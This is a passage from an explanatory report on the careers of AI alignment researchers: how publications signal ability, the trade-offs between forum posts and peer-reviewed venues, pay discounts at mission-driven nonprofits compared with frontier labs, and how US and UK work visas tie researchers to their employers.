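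Publications give outsiders further evidence of a researcher's ability. Suppose 60 percent of the strong researchers and 20 percent of the weaker ones have a paper at a major conference. Among those who leave in an ordinary year, published researchers are then as likely to be strong as weak, so they get offers of 120. Those without a paper get about 99. If the institute let nobody publish, and outsiders knew this, they could infer nothing from the lack of a paper, and everyone would again get offers of 105. The ban therefore lowers offers by 15 for researchers who would have published and raises them by about 6 for everyone else.

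A job title is also evidence of a worker's ability. *Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency* (Waldman 1984) models a market in which other firms can see a worker's job but not her ability. A promotion might raise her output by 5 but attract offers that force her employer to pay her 15 more, so the employer leaves her in the junior job. Waldman found that this inefficiency tends to be worse when skills are less specific to the firm, because rivals can then use more of what she knows. An employer might also discourage publishing, because papers can reveal a researcher's ability to rivals and raise the pay needed to keep her.

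Some evidence contradicts these models. They imply that pay should grow less for workers who change jobs than for similar workers who stay. *A Test of Adverse Selection in the Market for Experienced Workers* found little or no sign of this, and most of its estimates suggested the opposite. References and interviews may give ordinary employers enough information about applicants. They would help an alignment theorist less if the people interviewing her had never heard of her referees or her subject.

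### What a forum post lacks

Much of the early research on alignment appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. These totals do not show how much forum work eventually reached an academic audience, and nobody seems to have tracked how many posts became papers.

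Practice varies between universities, but hiring committees rarely have time to read everything applicants have written, so they usually look at where the work appeared, who has cited it and what the referees say. Computer science departments give the most weight to papers at the main conferences, while mathematics and philosophy departments look mainly for journal articles. Fellowship committees want similar evidence, and publications can also support some visa applications.

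Forum posts are not peer reviewed, and citation databases often miss them. Even people searching for safety research can overlook them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built by starting with about 350 papers and collecting some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. This method under-represents blog posts and other work that is not on arXiv.

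The last column of this table is a judgment and would differ somewhat between fields.

| Outlet | Who checks the work | Time to appear | Weight with a hiring committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Any reader who comments | Immediate | Very little |
| arXiv preprint | Moderators, but no peer reviewers | Days | Some, especially if others cite it |
| Workshop paper | Reviewers, often briefly | Months | A little more |
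| Main conference or established journal | Expert reviewers | Months, sometimes years | Most |

Authors who post on forums get comments within hours or days from the most interested readers, and they can correct their posts at any time. Forum readers may also understand alignment theory better than a journal's reviewers, who often don't know the problems that motivate it. But only the most popular informal work tends to get deep expert review, according to *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out plans for a new publication.

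Careful readers can also disagree widely about informal work. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, compared the MIRI research it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A donor who knew many Oxford mathematics students thought the comparison unfair, partly because stating a vague problem in technical terms was itself an achievement. A hiring committee would have had trouble deciding who was right.

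### Research that nobody outside could read

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it decided to release them, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Its leaders worried that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, where they didn't have to consider this risk before sharing an idea. MIRI also wanted researchers to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to people who would probably get little from them.

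MIRI expected secrecy to make it substantially harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, collaborate and get useful criticism. It did not list the effect on its employees' chances of finding other work. That effect probably differed between employees. A software engineer can show their skill in a coding test even if all their recent code is secret, but a theorist's best evidence of skill is usually their written work.

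Abram Demski, a researcher who lost his job when MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He found it hard to see how such work could do good. He also thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, although MIRI had expected secrecy to speed it up. He planned to post more on the forums and perhaps write academic papers.

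This is only one person's account, but it shows how useful a forum reputation can be among the forum's readers. Readers who said they had learned from his earlier work signed up to support him, one of them at $500, which was his highest tier at the time. He later obtained grants and donations that funded his research through 2026. A colleague whose work had all been secret would have had much less to show those donors.

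### Whether to write the paper

In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger, who works in a university computer science department, urged alignment researchers outside academia to submit their work to machine-learning conferences, because they were not reaching people with relevant expertise whom they did not already know. When they told him that nobody had the time or motivation, he concluded that funders might have to make grants conditional on such papers.

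He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to approach the people already working on a topic and stronger researchers are less likely to arrive and outdo them. Other commenters found this implausible, since anyone can read a forum post for free, and thought it more likely that researchers avoided academic writing because it was tedious. Such protection would also hurt a researcher who had to leave, because outsiders who had never seen her work could not compete to hire her.

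In the discussion of *Publish or perish*, Steven Byrnes, who studies alignment using ideas from neuroscience, replied that writing conference papers could cut some people's other work by half or more and push them toward topics that suit a conference. He had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time on journal articles. Another participant, who had left neuroscience for LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas".

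David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, thought Byrnes was unusually good at approaching other scientists. Byrnes also had a doctorate, and early-career researchers without one would struggle to be taken seriously unless they had a record outsiders could assess. Manheim added that much of a paper's benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own time will publish too little. Both arguments can be right, because an established researcher may gain little from another paper, while a first paper could greatly improve a newcomer's outside option.

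Turning a post into a paper can take much longer than writing the post. One author spent fewer than 20 hours writing a post about why people work on agent foundations, though he had done most of the reading and thinking beforehand. Converting it for arXiv took him another 89 hours and his coauthor, Manheim, perhaps 20 to 60. They thought the added text, figures and citations improved it, but that the time spent on margins and a more scholarly style did not. Converting an earlier post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it, took Manheim and others about 100 hours. By the time he described this work, the resulting paper had 57 citations.

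Good research can also fail to get onto arXiv. Neel Nanda submitted a PDF of his analysis of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data. The moderators rejected it as a blog post, then rejected a professionally formatted version too.

As with general training in Becker's theory, a small institute has little financial reason to pay for those 100 hours unless it wants the paper for its own reputation. Some scientists accept lower pay in return for permission to publish. A grant that covers the cost of writing up results would help those who cannot afford a pay cut.

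### New places to publish

Empirical researchers now have plenty of recognized venues. AI safety's share of papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. These figures come from a language model that classified the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by their titles and abstracts, so the exact share depends on how the model separated safety from neighboring topics.

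The safety papers included 657 on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations, so a theorist can point to fewer examples of work like hers at conferences that a hiring committee knows. These counts don't show that reviewers are harder on theory, because interpretability has far more researchers.

In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text had a clear link to a known safety organization or funder. Most of the others probably came from researchers outside the established safety community. University departments therefore have more people who can judge an alignment paper, but applicants for academic jobs face more competition.

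Theorists have begun to build their own venues. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical and conceptual alignment research, drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024. Its organizers then took more than eight months to publish nine papers, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025), partly because they had little experience of running a review process. They assigned reviews at random among people who had submitted papers, so many reviewed work outside their expertise.

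For the second issue of the ILIAD proceedings, the organizers aimed to finish within two months and offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, which could help readers from other fields. Google Scholar lists the papers, so other academics can find and cite them. The proceedings are non-archival, so a theorist can still publish the same work in an established journal, but a committee may give the ILIAD version little more credit than a workshop paper.

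The Alignment Journal, which Jess Riedel helped to start, is archival, meaning that its published version is the permanent one and authors cannot publish it again in another journal or conference. It plans to give every article a DOI, a permanent identifier that libraries and citation databases use. According to its announcement, *The Alignment Journal*, it began inviting selected authors to submit work in September 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. It seeks theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, and expects to reject benchmark papers and evaluations that add nothing to theory. It has no citation record yet, so hiring committees will have to judge it partly by its editors, who include professors at MIT and Stanford.

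Some theorists could also try philosophy. A free journal covering decision theory and the philosophy of AI opened in August 2026, according to LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026). An article there might strengthen an agent foundations researcher's application to a philosophy department, where a machine-learning paper would count for less.

### Who has made the move

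Universities now have groups that an alignment theorist could join, including the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT and the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. For someone known mainly for forum posts, the most practical route into academia is probably a doctorate with such a group, which would provide coauthors, academic referees and time to publish.

The best-documented theorists have mostly gained academic recognition without taking university jobs. Demski published papers in the 2024 and 2025 ILIAD proceedings while living on grants and donations. Two people he mentored coauthored the 2024 paper, so they now have a reviewed publication to show doctoral programs.

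Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, developed a mathematical approach to alignment that seeks provable guarantees that AI agents are safe. She now leads research at ALTER and CORAL, two organizations outside the university system. As a senior editor of the Alignment Journal, she also helps decide which alignment theory receives academic recognition.

Daniel Murfet, another of the journal's senior editors, moved in the opposite direction, leaving a post at the University of Melbourne equivalent to a tenured American professorship to become head of research at Timaeus. Any mathematics department can assess his earlier work in algebraic geometry, so he could probably return to a university more easily than a theorist who had published only on the forum could enter one.

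## Working for less pay out of commitment to a mission

Publishing improves a scientist's outside option, but many scientists also value it for its own sake, and an employer that allows it may be able to pay them less. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a person gives up in exchange for a valued feature of a job. A researcher who takes a lower salary at a nonprofit because she believes in its work makes a similar trade. If the nonprofit later changes that work, she may no longer accept the lower salary.

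### What biologists give up to publish

A simple comparison of salaries at firms that do and do not allow publishing is misleading, because the firms that allow it tend to hire better scientists. Suppose an able biologist could earn 80 in a job that lets her publish or 100 in one that doesn't, and a weaker biologist could earn 60 or 75. Either would give up a fifth of her pay to publish. But if the able one takes the publishing job and the weaker one doesn't, their salaries are 80 and 75, so permission to publish appears to raise pay.

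Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists looking for permanent research jobs and found 66 who had each received at least two research offers, 166 offers in total. When he ignored who had received each offer, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3 percent more, a difference he could not distinguish from zero. When he compared each person's offers with one another, those jobs paid about 25 percent less.

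The result held when Stern controlled for stock options, bonuses and promotion prospects. It became smaller and only marginally significant when he left out university jobs. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on the small number that did not. Firms whose scientists publish may also profit from learning of new discoveries sooner, and may share some of that profit as higher pay. The estimate is net of any such extra pay, so if firms do share the profit, the scientists valued publishing at more than 25 percent of their salaries.

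Scientists differ widely in how much pay they would give up to publish, which an average can hide. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of pay. But of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. In *The Price of Silence*, which reports a related survey of 1,400 life scientists, they asked for the lowest salary each would accept in industry jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

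These surveys recorded what people said they would accept, while Stern recorded real job offers. The samples also differed, since Stern recruited many of his biologists through leading research institutions, and Sauermann and Roach found that scientists from top institutions put a higher price on publishing. Both results could therefore be correct, but an employer cannot assume that a particular applicant will accept 25 percent less pay.

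The best scientists are still expensive to hire, even with the discount. Those who thought themselves especially able wanted more money to give up publishing, but they also expected higher pay in jobs that allowed it. An employer that lets them publish pays them less than it otherwise would, but still more than it would pay other scientists.

How long a scientist will accept lower pay depends partly on why she wants to publish. If she wants to advance knowledge, she may accept it for years. If she wants a record that will get her a better job, the lower salary is an investment, and Sauermann and Roach expect such people to ask for more later or leave. An alignment institute could easily mistake the second kind of researcher for a committed one, because both accept the same salary at first.

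### Pay, missions and control

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak model organizations whose staff care about what their work achieves. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. Effort lowers her payoff by e²/2. If the project succeeds, she receives a bonus b and satisfaction worth θ, which depends on how well the organization's mission matches her own. Her best choice is e = b + θ, so motivation and money are substitutes.

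With no fixed wage, her expected gain is (b + θ)²/2. To keep her when her outside option is worth u, the organization therefore has to offer a bonus of

b = √(2u) − θ

Suppose u is 0.18 and θ is 0.4. The bonus is then 0.2 and her effort 0.6, so her expected pay is 0.12. If a change of mission halves θ to 0.2, the bonus has to rise to 0.4, which keeps her effort at 0.6 and doubles her expected pay to 0.24. The increase of 0.12 offsets the satisfaction she expects to lose (0.6 × 0.2).

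The prediction is different for someone with a poor outside option, because the organization doesn't have to raise her pay to keep her. It sets the bonus at (π − θ)/2, where π is what success is worth to the organization, and her effort is (π + θ)/2. If π is 0.5, the same change of mission raises her bonus only from 0.05 to 0.15, and her effort falls from 0.45 to 0.35. An institute that redirects a theorist with few other job prospects may likewise keep him but get less effort from him, and wrongly take his staying as acceptance of the change.

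In this second case, a new mission benefits the organization only if it raises the sum of π and θ. The organization may turn down a change that its leaders would otherwise prefer, because the staff would work less hard. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why mission-led organizations often resist innovation, even when nobody is misjudging the research or defending a job. The loss of effort should also shrink as people who like the new mission replace those who do not.

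They also found that leaders can do better by choosing a mission between their own ideal and the worker's, if they can commit to it in advance. For example, an institute might keep part of a theory agenda while moving most of its work to experiments. Such a compromise reduces the need for extra pay, although hiring people who already agree with the leaders works better.

The model is theoretical, and the evidence for it is indirect. Besley and Ghatak cite studies showing that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do, as the model predicts. Those studies do not measure how staff pay changes when an employer changes its mission.

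A researcher may also value the right to choose her own work, whatever the mission is. In Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, a scientist with that right accepts a wage of R, the amount she could earn in another profession. A scientist whose employer decides for her requires

R + (1 − α)z

where α is the probability that she will like the project the employer wants and z is the cost to her of working on one she doesn't like.

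Suppose R is $200,000, z is $80,000 and α is 0.75. A scientist would take a job with control for $200,000 and one without it for $220,000. The extra $20,000 compensates her for a one-in-four chance of being unhappy with her work. But if the institute hires her with control and later assigns her to a project she already knows she dislikes, she needs $280,000 to stay. Aghion and colleagues assume that all the scientists at a given stage of research like or dislike the same project, so the institute might have to pay the extra $80,000 to everyone on the team at once.

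An employer can still gain by directing a scientist's work. Let p be the project's chance of success, V its value if it succeeds, and z the extra pay she requires to do work she would not have chosen. Left to choose, she works on the project with probability α, so directing her raises the project's expected value by (1 − α)pV and her wage by (1 − α)z. The employer gains if pV is greater than z. This condition is easier to meet close to a finished product than in early research, where many later steps can still fail. Aghion and colleagues argue that early research therefore belongs in universities, which can credibly promise not to interfere.

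Aghion and colleagues support their assumption with Stern's study, but its evidence on control is weaker than its evidence on publishing. Jobs that let biologists continue their existing projects did pay less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Stern accounted for the type of employer. In a separate ranking exercise, only 16 of 53 biologists named the same offer as both the best paid and the one with the most freedom to choose projects. However, Aghion and colleagues point out that observed pay gaps could understate what control is worth, because job offers provide no evidence about scientists who would never consider a job without it.

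### Commitment to an aim or to an agenda

Both models predict that if an organization changes the part of a job for which someone accepted lower pay, it will have to pay her more to keep her. Suppose a frontier lab offers a researcher $400,000 a year and a nonprofit pays her $200,000. If switching jobs costs her nothing and the lab job has no mission value for her, she stays at the nonprofit as long as its mission is worth at least $200,000 a year to her. If the nonprofit changes direction and that value falls to $120,000, it has to raise her pay by $80,000 to keep her.

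Someone who had valued the original mission at $260,000 and now values it at $120,000 would need the same $80,000 raise to stay. She loses $140,000 in value, but she was $60,000 better off at the nonprofit before the change. The raise needed to keep her therefore understates how much she dislikes the change.

How much a researcher loses when she is redirected to other work also depends on what she is committed to. One researcher may care about a particular method, perhaps because she finds its mathematics beautiful or helped to invent it. Another may care about reducing the risk from AI and value the method only as a way to do that. If the method fails, redirection takes the first researcher away from the work she cares about, but lets the second pursue her goal in another way.

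| In thousands of dollars a year | Committed to the method | Committed to reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the mission while the agenda looks promising | 200 | 200 |
| Value if the agenda fails and the nonprofit continues it | 200 | 120 |
| Value if the nonprofit replaces it with a better one | 120 | 200 |
| Raise needed if the nonprofit continues the agenda | 0 | 80 |
| Raise needed if it replaces the agenda | 80 | 0 |

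The second researcher loses nothing when the nonprofit drops the failing agenda, and would need a raise to stay if the nonprofit kept it. An organization that refuses to change direction for fear of losing committed staff could drive her away.

This assumes that she agrees the agenda is failing. If she thinks it is still the best way to reduce risk, she will oppose redirection as strongly as someone attached to the method. One way to tell the two apart is to ask each, before the results come in, what evidence would persuade her to stop. She may also want to make a large contribution herself. If her specialized skills would be much less useful in the new agenda, she loses something even if the change is good for the field.

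A researcher committed to an aim can be easier to redirect but harder to keep. If she thinks a frontier lab's safety team also reduces risk, and values that work at $150,000 a year, the lab job is worth $550,000 to her, and the nonprofit has to pay $350,000 to match it. The researcher attached to the method has no such alternative if only the nonprofit pursues it.

Some organizations tell applicants which kind of commitment they want. *Research Engineer/Scientist*, a job listing from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes choosing problems the field has neglected and moving on when others catch up. FAR.AI tells applicants that it pursues a range of projects and expands only the promising ones. People who join on those terms have less reason to see a change of direction as a broken promise. An institute founded on a single theory probably attracts more people who would take a pay cut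 only to work on that theory.

### What safety nonprofits pay

The assumed salary of $200,000 is realistic for some nonprofits and far too low for others. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* listing offers $120,000 to $190,000, depending on experience and location. Jobera's *Senior Research Scientist* (2026) lists $200,000 to $250,000 for a job at the Center for AI Safety. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* listing offers $286,000 to $503,000 in Berkeley. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists salaries of $204,000 to $385,000 in San Francisco and £136,000 to £258,000 in London for research on controlling AI systems at Apollo Research, which also sells a monitoring product.

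These jobs all involve empirical research or the engineering behind it. The last column compares the middle of each range with $425,000, the middle of Anthropic's range for alignment science.

| Employer and job | Advertised pay | Gap between midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 | 64% lower |
| Center for AI Safety, senior research scientist | $200,000–$250,000 | 47% lower |
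| Apollo Research, control research scientist (San Francisco) | $204,000–$385,000 | 31% lower |
| METR, member of technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 | 7% lower |

The gaps in total pay are larger, since Anthropic also gives its staff equity. But these percentages don't measure how much pay people give up for a mission. As in the simple salary comparison that Stern rejected, the employers may hire people of different ability and experience, and FAR.AI's range includes staff who live in cheaper places. It would be better to compare the competing offers that the same researchers received, but nobody seems to have collected them.

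METR's pay has also gone up with the skills it needs. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* job posting offers $402,048 to $578,583 to investigate security incidents inside frontier labs, more than Anthropic's range for alignment science. People with those skills can presumably also find well-paid work in computer security, so METR has to compete with employers outside AI safety.

American nonprofits must file tax returns that list the pay of their officers and some of their best-paid staff. These returns show what people were actually paid, but they cover few ordinary researchers. Redwood Research paid its chief scientist $323,000 in 2024, almost the same as the year before, according to Lucidodata's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. That is within the $250,000 to $450,000 range METR offers for another senior research job in *Research Stream Lead*. Redwood also reported paying $146,000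 to a member of technical staff who was listed only until July. If that was seven months of normal salary, the annual rate was about $250,000, but the $146,000 could include severance.

Senior pay can vary widely within one nonprofit. In 2024 MIRI paid its head researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $599,970, according to Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which draws on tax filings. MIRI paid its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, $241,531, according to Civic Intelligence's *Malo Bourgon*. Yudkowsky is among the best-known people in the field, so his pay is a poor guide to what MIRI's other researchers earned.

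Tax filings also roughly indicate whether a nonprofit could afford to pay staff to accept redirection. Redwood spent $2.92 million in 2024 and had $6.56 million in assets, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Raises of $80,000 for ten researchers would have added $800,000 a year, more than a quarter of its spending. METR took in $5.4 million more than it spent that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, so it could have afforded such raises more easily.

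### Whether mission-led employers should pay more

In the *Nature* essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) urge universities and mission-driven labs not to compete with technology companies on pay. They argue that science depends more on teams and strong institutions than on a few stars, and cite evidence that papers by larger teams have more impact. They want universities to raise pay for graduate students and postdocs, limit pay growth for prominent professors, and attract people by offering intellectual freedom and work in the public interest.

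One estimate is that researchers accept roughly 20 percent less pay for industry jobs that allow publishing. This supports the view that they value more than money, but the discount is too small to close the gap with frontier labs. A researcher who could earn $400,000 and would accept 20 percent less still wants $320,000. A nonprofit that pays $200,000 has to make up the other $120,000 through its mission, its colleagues or the freedom it offers. Sauermann and Roach's results also suggest that many applicants would not accept even a 20 percent cut.

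METR describes itself as mission-driven, but METR's *Careers* promises base salaries competitive with top AI labs, and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* says it may pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated range. The argument for this policy is that a mission is hard to achieve if the people best able to carry it out work elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak's model supports the policy when competing employers become more productive, because workers' outside options improve and even motivated workers eventually need more pay to stay.

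The better policy probably depends on whom an organization needs. FAR.AI's growth suggests that high pay is not essential for recruiting in general. METR sends small teams into frontier labs to investigate incidents, and would find it harder to replace one excellent investigator with several lower-paid ones. Sanders and Schneier wrote mainly about universities, which also train newcomers and can offer them academic careers.

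Low pay is an unreliable test of commitment, though it is sometimes defended as one. A salary of $200,000 attracts a researcher who could earn $400,000 elsewhere but values the mission at $220,000. It also attracts one who doesn't care about the mission and could earn only $180,000 elsewhere. The employer learns about an applicant's commitment only if it knows what she turned down. Even then, it may not know whether she gave up the money for the mission's aim, for the research agenda or to improve her résumé.

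Low salaries also exclude some committed people. A researcher with debts or children may care as much about AI risk as a colleague with family money, but be unable to accept $150,000 in an expensive city. If mostly young or wealthy people can afford to join, the organization is selecting its staff partly by their circumstances.

Those who do join may find it hard to save for a change of direction. Suppose two researchers each spend $100,000 a year and would need $50,000 to cover six months of unpaid retraining. One takes home $110,000 after tax and the other $250,000. The first needs five years to save enough, and the second needs four months. The first researcher would lose less pay if her research agenda ended, but she may have to take the first job that uses her existing skills, which gives her a reason to want the agenda to continue.

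An employer that doesn't match lab salaries can still reduce this problem by paying staff while they learn. METR offers a benefit that covers fees for courses and conferences. For someone who has to learn a new field, the larger cost is usually the months without salary.

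## Visas that tie researchers to an employer

A researcher whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country after losing it, even if she still has savings to pay for months of retraining or job search. An employer sponsors a foreign worker by asking the government to let her do a particular job. If she wants to change employers, the new one usually has to make its own request. If she loses her job, she has a limited time to find another sponsor.

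A researcher on an employer-sponsored visa may have skills as general as a citizen's, but fewer employers can hire her, and they have to act faster. Sponsorship is therefore a friction of the kind Acemoglu and Pischke described, because it in effect makes her general skills specific to her current employer.

### American visas

The H-1B is the main American visa for jobs that require a degree. The employer files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). Each petition covers up to three years, and the total is normally limited to six. Most companies must first win a place in an annual lottery. The limit is 85,000 places, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to the National Immigration Forum's *H-1B Proposed Rule Would Replace Random Lottery System* (2025).

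A worker who has won a visa place doesn't need another to change companies. She can start the new job as soon as the new employer files its petition, according to the law firm Miller Mayer. If she loses her job first, USCIS may let her stay for up to 60 days, or until her visa status expires if that is sooner. The period starts the day after her employment ends, according to Biz Legal Services (2024).

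USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), which the agency has since archived, lists ways for a worker who has lost her job to stay longer in the United States. They include applying for a different visa status or, if she qualifies, for permanent residence. However, Temple University warns in its copy of the guidance that some of these options do not let her work.

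Universities and government or nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the annual limit, so they can file at any time of year. A company can also use the exemption for someone who spends at least half their working time on duties at one of these institutions, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

The exemption helps a small alignment nonprofit hire from abroad, but it no longer applies if the researcher moves to a company. If she has only ever worked for exempt employers, she can move to a university immediately, but a frontier lab normally has to enter her in the lottery in March. If she is selected, she can usually start in October.

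The exemption for nonprofits may change. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, sent the White House a proposal to change who qualifies but did not release the text (Espinoza Jaen, 2026). The human resources association SHRM expected the proposal to affect universities and nonprofit research organizations.

The O-1 visa has no annual limit, but it is for people with extraordinary ability. An employer or agent has to file the petition, usually with evidence such as publications, citations and letters from experts. A researcher whose best work is secret or only on a forum will find it harder to provide this evidence. An O-1 holder who loses her job also has up to 60 days to stay in the country, but she can't start a new job until USCIS approves a new petition.

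A researcher with a green card, which gives permanent residence, no longer needs a sponsor. In the most common employment-based route, an employer first tests whether a suitable American worker is available and then petitions for her. People with extraordinary ability, or whose work is in the national interest, can petition for themselves. Because green cards are limited by country of birth, many applicants from India wait more than a decade.

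If a researcher changes employer early in the process, the new employer generally has to start again, although she can often keep her place in the queue. Once her final application has been pending for 180 days, she can usually move to a job in the same or a similar occupation. A researcher who petitions for herself can avoid much of this dependence on an employer, but she still needs permission to live and work in the country while she waits.

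### The $100,000 charge and the new lottery

In September 2025, President Trump ordered a $100,000 charge on certain new H-1B petitions. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that the charge did not apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the United States. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), people inside the country could also extend or change their status without the charge if USCIS approved the request. But the American Institute of Physics pointed out that universities and research nonprofits had no general exemption.

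A federal judge ruled against the $100,000 H-1B fee on June 8, 2026, in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026) reported that USCIS could still collect the fee while the ruling was paused, but an appeals court ended the pause on July 24. DHS then said it would not collect the fee while the ruling stood, according to Adams and Reese's *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026).

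Trump renewed the order on September 18 in The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). The renewal runs until September 21, 2027, but it did not lift the court's ban on collecting the charge, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025), updated that month. At the time, appeals were still pending from the government and from the US Chamber of Commerce, which had lost a separate challenge to the charge.

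DHS has also proposed a different fee that could matter more to nonprofit staff. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit, an amount DHS calculated by dividing about $8.8 billion of immigration costs by 85,000 petitions. Exempt employers would not pay it, nor would companies that hire someone who already has a lottery place. If DHS adopts the rule, it will cover petitions filed in 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree.

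A researcher who moves from a nonprofit exempt from the visa lottery to a frontier lab normally needs a lottery place for the first time, so the lab would apparently have to pay the proposed fee. Under the 2025 order, the lab could probably have avoided the charge because she was already in the country. The proposed fee comes to about $34,000 a year over a three-year visa, which a lab offering her $400,000 could absorb more easily than a small company offering $150,000.

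Higher pay also improves a researcher's chance of winning a place in the visa lottery. Since February 27, 2026, applicants have received one to four entries, depending on their wage level, according to the blog MU Visa Advisor. These levels compare the offer with pay for the same occupation in the same area. When DHS proposed the change, it estimated that applicants at the lowest level would have about a 15 percent chance and those at the highest about 61 percent. Even a researcher at the highest level could therefore miss out and have to wait a year to try again.

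### British visas

A UK Skilled Worker visa requires an employer with a government license to sponsor the researcher in a job that meets minimum skill and pay requirements. To change employers, she needs a new sponsorship certificate and has to apply to update her visa. Unlike an H-1B holder, she has to wait for approval before starting the new job.

If a researcher loses her job, her employer reports it to the Home Office, which normally shortens her visa so that it ends 60 days after its decision. If she submits a new application before the visa ends, she can stay while the Home Office considers it. Because the Home Office has to process the report first, she may have somewhat longer than 60 days after her last day at work, but she cannot count on it.

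The Global Talent visa does not depend on an employer. An approved body, such as the Royal Society or UK Research and Innovation, usually endorses the applicant as a leader or potential leader in her field. She can then change jobs, work for herself or live on a research grant without asking the Home Office. Getting the endorsement early in her career would make it much less risky to change her research agenda later.

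| Route | Who sponsors | Changing employer | After losing a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B at a company | The company | New petition, can start once filed | Up to 60 days |
| H-1B at an exempt nonprofit | The nonprofit | The same for another exempt employer, but normally a lottery place for a company | Up to 60 days |
| O-1 | Employer or agent | New petition, must wait for approval | Up to 60 days |
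| Green card, once granted | Nobody | No permission needed | No deadline |
| UK Skilled Worker | Licensed employer | New application, must wait for approval | Usually 60 days from the Home Office's decision |
| UK Global Talent | Nobody | No permission needed | Until the visa expires |

### Two researchers with the same skills

Suppose an American nonprofit closes its only research agenda and dismisses two equally skilled experimenters, each with enough savings for six months. One is a citizen. The other is on a cap-exempt H-1B, so she has only 60 days to search for a job. The citizen has a 25 percent chance each month of receiving a suitable offer. Half of those offers would come from companies that cannot hire the visa holder without a lottery place, so her monthly chance is 12.5 percent.

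| | Citizen | H-1B holder |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find work | 6 months | 2 months |
| Chance of a usable offer each month | 25% | 12.5% |
| Chance of finding one in time | 82% | 23% |
| Chance with three months' extra notice | 92% | 49% |

The two-month limit and the need for an exempt employer both reduce the H-1B holder's chances of finding work. If every employer could hire her, she would have a 44 percent chance of finding work within two months. If she had the full six months but still needed an exempt employer, her chance would be 55 percent. An O-1 would give her access to more employers, but only if she qualified and could prepare the petition quickly.

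The 60 days normally start when her employment ends, so three more months of employment would double her chance, while severance pay would help her much less. The nonprofit could keep her employed to finish papers and document code. Once the 60 days have begun, even a generous grant to work independently would not by itself let her stay.

The visa can also keep a researcher at a nonprofit that changes direction instead of closing. In the earlier example, an experimenter left a redirected institute because a lab job was then worth $20,000 more to her, after subtracting the cost of moving. If visa difficulties added $50,000 to that cost, she would stay.

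She would have a strong reason to oppose closing the nonprofit but a weaker one to oppose redirection, since it lets her keep her job. This differs from the position of someone with agenda-specific skills, who could lose from either. (If her duties changed enough, the nonprofit might have to file an amended petition, so even redirection could carry some risk.)

### How often sponsored workers move

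*How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt and Xie, 2019) used a large American survey of graduates to compare visa holders with similar natives. The two groups changed employer voluntarily at similar rates. But visa holders' moves rose sharply when they received permanent residence, which suggests that many had postponed moving until then. Hunt and Xie estimated that waiting for permanent residence reduced voluntary moves by about 20 percent.

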